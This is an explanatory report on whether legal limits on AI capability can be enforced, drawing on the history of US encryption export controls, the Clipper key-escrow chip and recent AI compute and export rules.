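# Can legal limits on AI capability be enforced? The record of weakened encryption and the first attempts with AI

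## What a capability ceiling is and how to judge whether one can be enforced

A capability ceiling is a legal limit on how capable an AI system may be, or on an input to its capability, such as the amount of computation used to train it. A related idea is the built-in weakness, a flaw or limit that a maker deliberately puts into a product to satisfy a government or to prevent misuse. Both ideas were applied to other technologies before AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces American attempts to impose such limits, from strong encryption, which the US government classed as a munition in the 1990s, to advanced chips from 2022 and then two AI models that were already in public use when an order was issued against them in June 2026.

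Suppose a legislature forbids any AI system that is better than a skilled professional at breaking into computer networks. Someone has to choose the test, the professional to compare against, and how many attempts and which tools the system gets. Someone also has to check the systems, including those that a developer uses only in-house. And something has to stop a company, a foreign laboratory or a hobbyist with a downloaded copy from exceeding the limit.

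### Five places to set a limit

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds data through the program while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights are the valuable part because outsiders can often look up or reconstruct the surrounding code far more easily than they could train new weights, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to complete 10²⁵ operations, while ten thousand such chips working perfectly in step would need under twelve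 days.

Lawmakers can intervene at several points along this path, beginning with the chip. The 2025 rule's main threshold was a score of 4800 on an index called total processing performance, and chips at or above it needed an export licence. Lawmakers could instead limit the training run by capping the number of operations used to train one model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses building such a cap into the hardware by physically limiting how chips connect to one another, so that nobody can assemble a cluster big enough for a run over the cap.

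Once training ends, the model is a file that a rule can cover. The 2025 rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski give the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, so the amount of computation used in training would have determined which weights needed a licence. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The rule had also exempted open-weight models, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines as models whose trained weights third parties can download, run and adapt.

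Users of a hosted model never receive the file. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A limit on the service governs what it will do and for whom. The June 2026 order was a limit of this kind. It cut off foreign persons from two models made by the AI developer Anthropic and in effect forced a worldwide shutdown, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare notes.

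The remaining option is to limit measured ability itself, regardless of the hardware or method behind it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

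Several of these examples are export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign persons. An export control governs who may have a product but leaves the maker free to sell something stronger at home, so it is not quite a ceiling. For buyers abroad the effect is much the same, since the best product they can get without a licence is one just under the limit. A maker that cannot keep its foreign and domestic customers apart may end up applying the foreign limit to everyone.

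Under US law, an export can take place entirely inside the country. The legal definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), covers shipments and transmissions out of the United States, but also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, a "deemed export". A foreign engineer who reads controlled source code in California can therefore receive an export. The deemed-export clause leaves out object code, the form of a program that a machine runs directly. It also does not apply to naturalised citizens and permanent residents, according to the bureau's guidance page *Deemed exports*.

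A hosted model does not fit this scheme well. Woodward and Rogoyski report that before June 2026, foreign remote access to American software services had not generally counted as an export. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of computing an answer, or the capability.

### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

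A capability ceiling forbids developers from exceeding it. Many of the numerical thresholds in AI law only require developers who cross them to report, test or take precautions, after which they may carry on.

The 10²⁵ figure in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is a threshold of this milder sort. It triggers extra duties but doesn't stop anyone from training a model with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the consequences. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The developer may also argue that its model is not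 among the most capable, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission has been able to fine developers who do not comply since 2 August 2026.

The distinction matters because a threshold can be quite inaccurate and still work. If a harmless model is above the 10²⁵ threshold, its developer files some paperwork and can contest the presumption. If a dangerous model is below it, the Commission can still designate that model based on its capabilities. A flat ban at the same number would outlaw the harmless model and permit the dangerous one. It would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide training runs, since declaring one would mean giving it up.

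Licensing falls between the two and can be closer to either. The 2025 rule set a "presumption of denial" for certain large chip orders, which is effectively a ceiling for the buyer.

### Four questions to ask of any ceiling

Whether a ceiling can work depends on whether lawmakers can specify the limit, whether anyone can verify compliance, whether the limit stays in place, and how much it burdens those who comply.

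A well-specified limit lets a developer know before starting work, and an inspector check afterwards, whether a system is within it. The quantity it limits should also track the danger. Encryption comes close to this ideal. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can unscramble it. Key length is measured in bits, or binary digits, and a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, which a computer testing a million keys a second would exhaust in under thirteen days. Each additional bit doubles the work. American officials could therefore use a number of bits to limit exported encryption in the 1990s. That number also set an upper bound on a cipher's strength, because an attacker who can try every key will find the right one, however clever the cipher.

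No measure in AI is both easy to count and a reliable limit on ability. Training compute can be counted, but capping it does not limit ability the way a short key limits secrecy. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability, so next year's model can do more under the same cap. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of compute-based rules, along with narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. Article 51 of the AI Act appears to address the problem by requiring the Commission to amend the Act's compute figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A ceiling on measured ability would limit the right thing, but less precisely, because "human cognitive performance" across "a broad range" of tasks is not a number and two honest testers could disagree about it.

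Hoefer adds that anyone drafting a capability limit must choose when it applies. A rule can apply whenever a model has a sensitive capability, or only when the model materially expands what an adversary could already do with other tools. The narrower version keeps controls rare, but it requires officials to know what every rival product can do. Part of this problem is what export lawyers call foreign availability, which means that equivalent products exist outside the regulator's reach. The broader version is far easier to administer but could cover nearly every leading model. Hoefer notes that the US government already tests leading models before release under agreements with the major developers, but that as of June 2026 it had published no standard tying test results to restrictions.

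Good verification lets an inspector confirm compliance without taking the developer's word for it, and find violators who never declared themselves. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, but seeing a data centre from outside does not reveal what it is computing. Sastry and colleagues suggest a chip registry, mandatory reports from cloud companies and workload monitoring that preserves privacy, though they concede that some ideas of this kind still need fundamental research.

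Ability is harder to check because a capability evaluation, a test meant to measure what a model can do in a given field, can show that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one. A model that fails may have been given poor instructions or the wrong tools. Enforcing a ceiling requires evidence that the model lacks the ability, and if a bill also covers systems someone could "easily" modify, testers must show that no easy modification would provide it.

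A limit can fail because someone removes it from the product, or because technology elsewhere surpasses it while the product still complies. A judgment about whether a limit can be enforced should therefore state how long it should hold and how much skill, money or hardware it takes to undo. It also matters whether the regulator can correct a mistake. The operator of a hosted model can tighten its rules overnight, but no one can recall weights that have escaped. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for controlling weights, since a thief can instantly copy them anywhere in the world.

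A company's lost sales are the easiest harm to count, but a built-in weakness also exposes a product's honest users to anyone else who finds it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals for compute rules can threaten privacy and concentrate power. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored local copies, so the regulator sees less than before. That is partly a prediction, and some of the survey evidence Gomes cites concerns office workers using AI tools their employers had prohibited, which is very different from a state evading a treaty. Still, the argument is a reason to judge a limit by whether it burdens the people it is meant to stop at least as heavily as those who would have obeyed it anyway.

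### The comparison with encryption

People who doubt that AI capability ceilings can be enforced usually compare AI to encryption. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers that came out of a workshop in Oxford, contains an early version of this comparison. An appendix lists four similarities between AI and cryptography: both run on general-purpose hardware, both are immaterial because they are algorithms, both have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and both can protect as well as harm.

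Together, these make a strong argument. If the controlled thing is information, one leak is enough, because every later copy is free. If it runs on ordinary computers, inspectors have no special machine to look for. Banks, hospitals and shops need it, so governments cannot ban it, and any limit has to allow most uses. Because it is used for defence as well as attack, weakening it harms the people the rule is supposed to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski give a similar account of the history. Knowledge of ciphers spread through academic publication and open-source software, industry pressed for change, and by 2000 the US government had largely dismantled its controls. They see open-weight models as the same problem in a new form. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, similarly conclude that the United States cannot use export controls to stop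 the spread of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

Brundage and colleagues made a somewhat weaker claim. They worried that the similarity would lead governments to copy the cryptography controls by default, a course they thought policymakers should avoid "or at least take very cautiously". They also noted that attackers can get software and research findings much more easily than the accompanying hardware.

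The main counterclaim starts from that hardware and comes partly from the same people, since Brundage, Avin and Haydn Belfield signed both the 2018 report and the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. The later paper accepts the encryption argument for most of what goes into AI, because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. Computing hardware is different. Large clusters are detectable, suppliers can exclude a buyer because chips are physical objects, and officials can measure and verify computing power. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, whereas anyone with a personal computer could write and run a strong cipher.

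The second half of the counterclaim concerns delivery. Someone who obtained an encryption program had a complete, permanent copy, while someone who uses a hosted model has only an account, and the operator can refuse a request, change the model or close the account. The 2025 rule relied on this arrangement. It restricted where the weights of closed models could go but placed no new restriction on using those models through an API. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the move from controlling things to controlling access as the real novelty of the June 2026 order.

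Both halves have limits. Chip scarcity constrains building a frontier model much more than running a finished one, and Gomes notes that compressed versions of open-weight models already run on consumer hardware. Hosting doesn't fully contain a model's ability either, because a rival can train its own model on a stronger hosted model's answers and gain some of that ability, a practice called distillation. So the two sides disagree partly because they have different objects in mind. An algorithm or a published set of weights behaves much like a cipher, while a chip factory or a server behind a login does not, and a ceiling on AI ability has to deal with all of them.

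It is much less clear how long the controllable parts will stay necessary. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues considered "central access", in which customers use a provider's AI without holding the technical details. This was meant to allow wide use and limit abuse. They left open how such a system could remain viable once cheaper processing power and more widely available expertise let more people do without the provider.

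## The 40-bit limit on exported encryption, 1992 to 2000

Until the end of 1996, American law classed encryption software as a munition. Companies needed the State Department's approval to export anything on its Munitions List, which covered programs that keep information secret and "technical data" about how to write them. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national interest, could take as long as they liked, and did not have to defend the decision in court, according to *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council study of cryptography policy. The Commerce Department ran a milder list for goods with both civilian and military uses. After one government review, the maker of a product on that list could usually sell it abroad freely. Software companies therefore wanted their products moved to the Commerce Department's list.

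On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on a way to do this, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). A mass-market program would qualify automatically if it scrambled data with a 40-bit key and either RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security. The program also had to give users no way to lengthen the key or swap the cipher. The National Research Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, found none, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise.

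The 1992 conditions also capped keys for RSA, the most common public-key method, at 512 bits. A shopper's browser and a shop's server start with no shared secret, so the browser creates a key for the session and encrypts it with the server's public key, which anyone may know. Only the server has the matching private key. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the key's length is the length of that product. Anyone who factors the product can work out the private key. RSA keys must be much longer than cipher keys to be equally strong, because factoring methods are much faster than trying every possibility. Someone who factors a server's RSA key can also read every session that relied on it, rather than the single session exposed by guessing a 40-bit key.

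Some customers could get stronger encryption. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American-controlled firms could generally get licences for their foreign offices. But mass-market software with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own 56-bit cipher, stayed under the munitions rules.

### How long forty bits lasted

Critics thought from the start that 40 bits were too few. *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel's news report on the agreement, gave an estimate that a computer executing 100 million instructions a second would take a year to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. Avadis Tevanian, director of system software at the computer maker NeXT, said that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. Jim Bidzos, RSA Data Security's president, expected the main threat to come from engineers using their employers' computers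 at night without permission.

A computer that tests a million keys a second needs at most 13 days to find a 40-bit key, and half that on average. A DES key has 56 bits. The 16 extra bits multiply the number of possible keys by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so the same computer would need about 2,280 years to try them all.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted order placed with Netscape, the company behind the leading web browser, and challenged readers to decrypt it. The session used the exportable form of SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic. Its key was nominally 128 bits long, but the browser sent 88 of those bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 to guess. The 88 public bits changed from session to session, so an attacker could not prepare one table of answers for all sessions. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, found the 40 secret bits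 in August. Another team had found them about two hours earlier, even though it had started with the wrong half of the possible keys.

The table lists this break and the main ones that followed. Its sources are the National Research Council's account and Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time taken | Average keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | 850,000 |
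| August 1995 | 40 bits | Machines of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 4.5 million |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days | 830,000 |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | A Berkeley computer cluster and some other machines | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| Early 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days | 144 million |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days | 4.8 billion |
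| Early 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers' machines | 39 days | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The same machine plus volunteers | 22 hours | 199 billion |

Doligez concluded that the export version could not keep out amateurs and warned people not to trust it with a credit card number. A reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995), objected that nobody would use 120 workstations to steal one card number when there were hundreds of cheaper ways to get one. The objection was fair in August 1995, when Netscape put the cost of a break at $10,000 or more in computing time. It weakened five months later, when a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke the encryption on a single machine at a reported cost of $584 per session.

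The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built the July 1998 machine for less than $250,000. It found the right key after searching only a quarter of the DES keys, and a complete search would have taken a little over nine days. At the same speed, searching every 40-bit key would take 12 seconds.

If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a limit on key length has to rise by one bit every eighteen months to stay equally strict. Public attackers improved much faster than that. Their search rate grew about 104,000-fold between August 1995 and July 1998, which more than offset the extra 16 bits in a DES key. Volunteers pooling their machines over the internet had reached 19 billion keys a second by early 1998, and the foundation's single machine, built only to search for DES keys, then beat them. Part of the gain came from switching targets from RC4 to DES,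 which suits special-purpose chips better. Officials should have expected this progress. Clayton notes that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design in 1977 for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day, and that by 1993 Michael Wiener had a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would need three and a half hours.

The 512-bit limit on RSA keys lasted longer. In 1999 a team used 292 machines and a Cray supercomputer to factor RSA-155, a 512-bit challenge number. Preparation took 2.2 months and factoring took another 5.2. On 14 July 2026, Heinrichs and Januszewski reported in *cuda-mpqs* that they had factored the same number entirely on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI.

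The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, raised it to 862 bits on 3 September 2026 with the company's coding agent, Devin. One of the people behind the 2020 record told Scientific American that the 862-bit number should take about three times as much computation as the 829-bit one (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit cipher key. Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with the company's model Claude and published the two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). According to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the AI agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the work used machines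 that were otherwise idle.

Ivezic considers 2,048-bit keys, typical today, still out of reach of ordinary computers. But Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of data-centre GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* records that US officials chose that length when they next raised the export limit on public keys, at the end of 1998.

### How companies complied

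Netscape made two versions of its browser. The boxed version, for sale in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys. The version on the internet had export-grade encryption, because people abroad could download it. Downloading was so much easier than buying the box that most American users had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which domestic customers could replace with a stronger one if they knew about it and took the trouble.

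Writing the same program with two key lengths cost little. The National Research Council found that the larger expense was marketing, supporting and maintaining two product lines for years afterwards. American vendors made about half their sales abroad, so many sold the weaker product everywhere. As a result, the export limit worked much like a domestic limit for many integrated products, although the law did not restrict encryption sold in the United States.

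IBM's Commercial Data Masking Facility let the company keep using DES, for which it already had hardware. The published method scrambled a 56-bit key with a fixed constant, set 16 of the 56 bits to zero, and scrambled the result again with a second constant. The resulting key worked in ordinary DES equipment, but there were only 2⁴⁰ possible keys. An attacker who knew the constants could generate those keys and try no others.

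Later in the decade, officials allowed exported browsers to use stronger encryption with banks. Netscape called this feature International Step-Up, and Microsoft called it Server Gated Cryptography. The browser began a connection with 40-bit encryption and inspected the server's certificate, a digitally signed file that identifies the site. If an approved company had issued the certificate with a special marker, the browser restarted the connection with 128-bit encryption. The government could then decide who got strong encryption by controlling a small number of certificate issuers.

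Every exported browser already contained the strong cipher, but a certificate check kept it switched off. Fortify, an Australian program that took no special skill to run, altered Netscape's export browser to use 128-bit encryption with any server that supported it.

### Routes around the rule

The best-known case of uncontrolled export began in 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated Zimmermann over the export for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

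By then PGP's supporters had found that they could legally export the program as a printed book. In 1994 the State Department had ruled that a textbook containing source code for ciphers, the human-readable form that programmers write, could be exported, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed a newer version, which ran to thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled a working program.

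Two lawsuits turned that distinction into a constitutional question. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish and discuss his own encryption algorithm. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and she later found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it required permission before publication. A federal appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion that autumn to rehear the case.

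Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the web. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a licence, but would need one to export the same code in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the government in 1998 because he considered source code mostly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 another appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. By then the government had rewritten the rules, so neither case produced a final judgment on the old limit. A complete victory would have protected people who publish code, but not necessarily companies that sell finished programs.

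Buyers abroad could also get encryption from companies outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 foreign products with encryption from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries at the end of 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, and judged the products' average quality comparable to that of American ones. They describe one German firm, Brokat, that won half of Europe's internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers had.

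An industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls partly funded this survey, and some of the increase may be due to better searching. A count of products is also a poor guide to foreign availability. When the National Research Council's committee read the brochures for foreign products in an earlier version of the survey, it found serious mistakes. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and another product's manual suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". American products were not necessarily better, but few foreign companies built encryption into the ordinary office software that most people used.

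American companies could also use foreign expertise. The committee noted that a firm could legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add encryption and resell the program. RSA Data Security announced a partnership under which Chinese government scientists would write new encryption software.

### From 40 bits to no limit

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. From 30 December exporters could ship 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Key recovery gives the government a way to read encrypted data and is related to key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys. Volunteers broke a message encrypted with 56-bit DES less than six months after the change took effect.

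At the end of 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that, after a technical review, it would allow exports with keys of any length to most customers outside countries it classed as supporters of terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, still required a review before sale, reports after export, and a licence to sell strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The remaining controls served mainly to give the government information about products, which had always been one of their purposes.

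The court cases, the broken keys and foreign competition all added to the pressure to relax the limit, and it is hard to say which mattered most. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) also points to the end of the Cold War, globalisation and rising demand for information technology. The United States had tried to avoid acting alone. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict encryption above a certain key length. But each member applies the agreement as it sees fit, and in 2000 the European Union abolished controls on encryption traded between EU countries. The United States then relaxed its rules for exports to those countries.

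### Whether the delay was a success

Intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that spying on communications would inevitably become harder, and the committee understood the export controls as a way to slow this down. By that standard, the breaking of a 40-bit key in 1995 proves little about whether the controls worked, because the agencies benefited for as long as most foreigners kept using weak encryption or none.

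There is decent evidence that the controls had some of their intended effect. Supporters pointed out that a significant share of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed adoption, since more than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States and foreign companies had not filled the gap. A January 1996 government study found no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign companies. The FBI told the committee that the controls may well have slowed encryption sales inside the United States too.

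But encryption was also rare among Americans, who could legally buy it at any strength. The committee concluded that the controls and a general lack of interest in security were probably both causes. Comparing Americans with foreigners cannot separate the two, because the export limit also weakened the encryption offered to Americans.

Strong encryption took about sixteen years to become the default after the limit was removed in January 2000. Browsers with 128-bit keys spread quickly, but the messaging service WhatsApp didn't finish encrypting all its users' messages end to end until 2016, and encrypted pages didn't become the majority of those loaded in the Firefox browser until early 2017. This delay suggests that other things, such as the price of certificates and indifference among website owners, held encryption back more than the law did.

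Defenders of the controls could answer that weak encryption in the first years of the web may have had effects long after 2000, since the committee observed that companies rarely replace software their operations depend on. That is plausible but hard to measure, and how much useful intelligence the agencies collected in the meantime is secret. The controls probably kept mass-market products weaker for a few years, but they had much less effect on determined opponents, because the major powers already wrote their own ciphers.

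### The four questions

A 40-bit key limit is about as precise as a regulator could want, yet firms complained constantly of uncertainty. Officials could use the number to settle only the simplest applications and decided most others case by case. They also claimed control over products with no encryption if a user could add some, although the regulations did not mention such products. One major vendor avoided dividing its software into separate modules for fear that an internal connection point would lead officials to deny it a licence. A law against AI systems that someone could "easily" modify to exceed a limit would raise the same difficulty. Key length was also no measure of other flaws. In September 1995 two Berkeley students found that Netscape's browser chose its keys so predictably that one workstation could recover them within hours.

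To verify compliance, the State Department sent a company test data and a key, and the company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. A correct result showed that the product could run the approved cipher correctly, but did not rule out a hidden, stronger setting. Officials had even less control over people who never applied for a licence, because a disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk. They were also unsure how to treat the internet. In 1994 the State Department suggested in a letter that a site could post controlled software if it kept the file in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice that the software was for Americans and Canadians only.

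The limit long outlasted its usefulness. Amateurs broke 40-bit encryption about three years after the 1992 agreement, but the limit still bound exporters without a key-recovery plan until the end of 1998. Code for the weak encryption remained in web software after the law changed, and attackers could still exploit it in 2015.

Nobody could establish the cost to business. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the National Research Council's committee could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100. Some companies would describe their problems only in confidence, because they feared that speaking openly would hurt their next licence application. The harm to users is clearer in individual cases. One multinational wanted to encrypt files at an office in China, but a Chinese company owned the office, so it did not easily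 qualify for the exemption for American-controlled firms. Intruders broke in and apparently copied the files, which encryption would have made much harder to read.

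## The Clipper chip and the attempt to build in government access

Limiting keys to 40 bits weakens encryption against anyone with a fast enough computer. In April 1993, while that limit still applied to exports, the Clinton administration proposed a more selective scheme in which the public would get a strong cipher and the government would hold copies of the keys, which investigators with legal authority could request. Companies could freely export products that used the scheme.

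In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a device that fitted between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative, a chip called Clipper. AT&T agreed to use Clipper in its phones instead of DES, and the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of them. AT&T recalled the DES model. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, but he learned of the plan from the newspaper.

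### How the escrow worked

The Clipper chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so there were about 17 million times as many possible keys. A machine that tested Skipjack keys as fast as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine tested DES keys would have needed about 430,000 years to try them all.

Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit unit key. Two federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department, each held one share of that key. A bit of the unit key was 1 where the two shares differed and 0 where they matched. Either share alone looked random, so stealing one agency's shares would have revealed nothing about any unit key.

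At the start of a call the two phones agreed on a session key, a fresh secret for that call only. The chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data so that a receiver can detect changes. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. To listen to a call, investigators had to:

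1. record the call and the access field that came with it;
2. decrypt the field with the family key, which revealed the serial number;
3. take the serial number to both agencies and collect a share of the unit key from each;
4. combine the shares, decrypt the session key with the result, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

Splitting the keys between two agencies protected them only until the agencies released them. Because the unit key never changed, anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every other call from that phone, including calls recorded before the warrant and calls made after it expired.

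### Blaze's test of the access field

The scheme depended on users sending a genuine access field, although they had good reason not to. The designers therefore made the receiving chip decrypt only after it had received a valid field. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum and could not verify that the encrypted session key inside was real.

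The NSA lent Blaze a prototype card for encrypting email, with a chip that worked much like Clipper, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He first tried a field from an earlier session and fields with a single bit flipped, and the card rejected them all. He then fed it random 128-bit blocks. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so each random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. After about that many tries, on average, the card accepted a block that contained no usable copy of the session key. An investigator who decrypted it would have found a meaningless serial number.

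*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the attack. The search took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype card, at some 26 tries a second. That wait would be long before a phone call but tolerable before sending a sensitive file, and using several cards in parallel would have shortened it. An attacker could use the government's strong cipher to communicate with ordinary, compliant Clipper devices without giving the government access through escrow.

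AT&T's spokesman objected that its phones, unlike the card, gave users no access to the field. This made the attack harder, but a determined user could have removed the chip from the phone and wired it to a computer. NIST (1994) replied that the scheme had met its basic objective, secure communication that still allowed authorised wiretaps, and that it was "strictly voluntary" for the private sector. NIST had a point, but anyone who wanted to avoid escrow could legally buy a different product, so the scheme would catch only criminals who chose encryption that the government had announced it could read.

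A longer checksum would have stopped this attack, because with 32 bits the average search on the same card would have taken about five years. Other attacks did not depend on the checksum's length. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes one in which Alice, while talking to Carol, sends an access field from Bob's phone. If Alice uses the same session key as in her call with Bob, the field is valid, and the police who decrypt it will conclude that Bob was speaking. Schneier notes that even if nobody ever did this, a defendant could claim in court that somebody had. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, also found attacks on Clipper and several rival escrow designs.

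### Why the market refused it

AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the escrow system. Its Clipper phones cost more than $1,000 each, and a buyer needed a second one at the other end of the line. The government adopted the system as a federal standard in February 1994, but private companies were free to ignore it, and nearly all did. The government placed its own order to start a market, but no substantial private demand followed.

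Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sound access field, largely because of cost. By the 1990s programmers could add encryption in software for almost nothing per copy, while Clipper needed a special chip. The government could not release a software version, because anyone could have copied the Skipjack cipher out of the program and used it without the escrow. Keeping the cipher secret therefore helped to enforce the scheme, but it also put buyers off. Five outside cryptographers examined Skipjack in 1993 and reported no serious weakness, but customers could not check this for themselves until the NSA published the cipher in 1998, after Clipper had failed.

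Allowing Clipper phones to be exported freely did little to increase sales abroad. A foreign bank that bought one would have left its keys with two US government agencies, and it could get encryption without that condition from companies outside the United States.

The key-recovery condition that the administration later attached to 56-bit exports was an attempt to revive the idea, and officials gave that up too.

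### The experts' objections

In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Schneier and Whitfield Diffie, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They distinguished recovering stored data from listening to calls, two needs that officials tended to conflate. A company may well want a spare key for its stored files, because losing the key means losing the data, but nobody needs one for a phone call, because the callers can just ring again. There was therefore little commercial demand for the access that mattered most to wiretappers. Governments also wanted access quickly, at any hour and without the user's knowledge, which no ordinary backup service has to provide. The group concluded that building such a system for the whole economy, across thousands of products and agencies, was far beyond what the field knew how to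 do securely.

All eleven joined four colleagues in 2015 to write *Keys Under Doormats*, after American and British officials had revived the idea. By then many messaging systems had adopted forward secrecy, which made escrow harder. With forward secrecy, devices create a new key for each session and delete it afterwards, so a thief who steals a long-term key can't read old messages. Escrow requires somebody to keep the session keys, or an equivalent means of recovering the messages.

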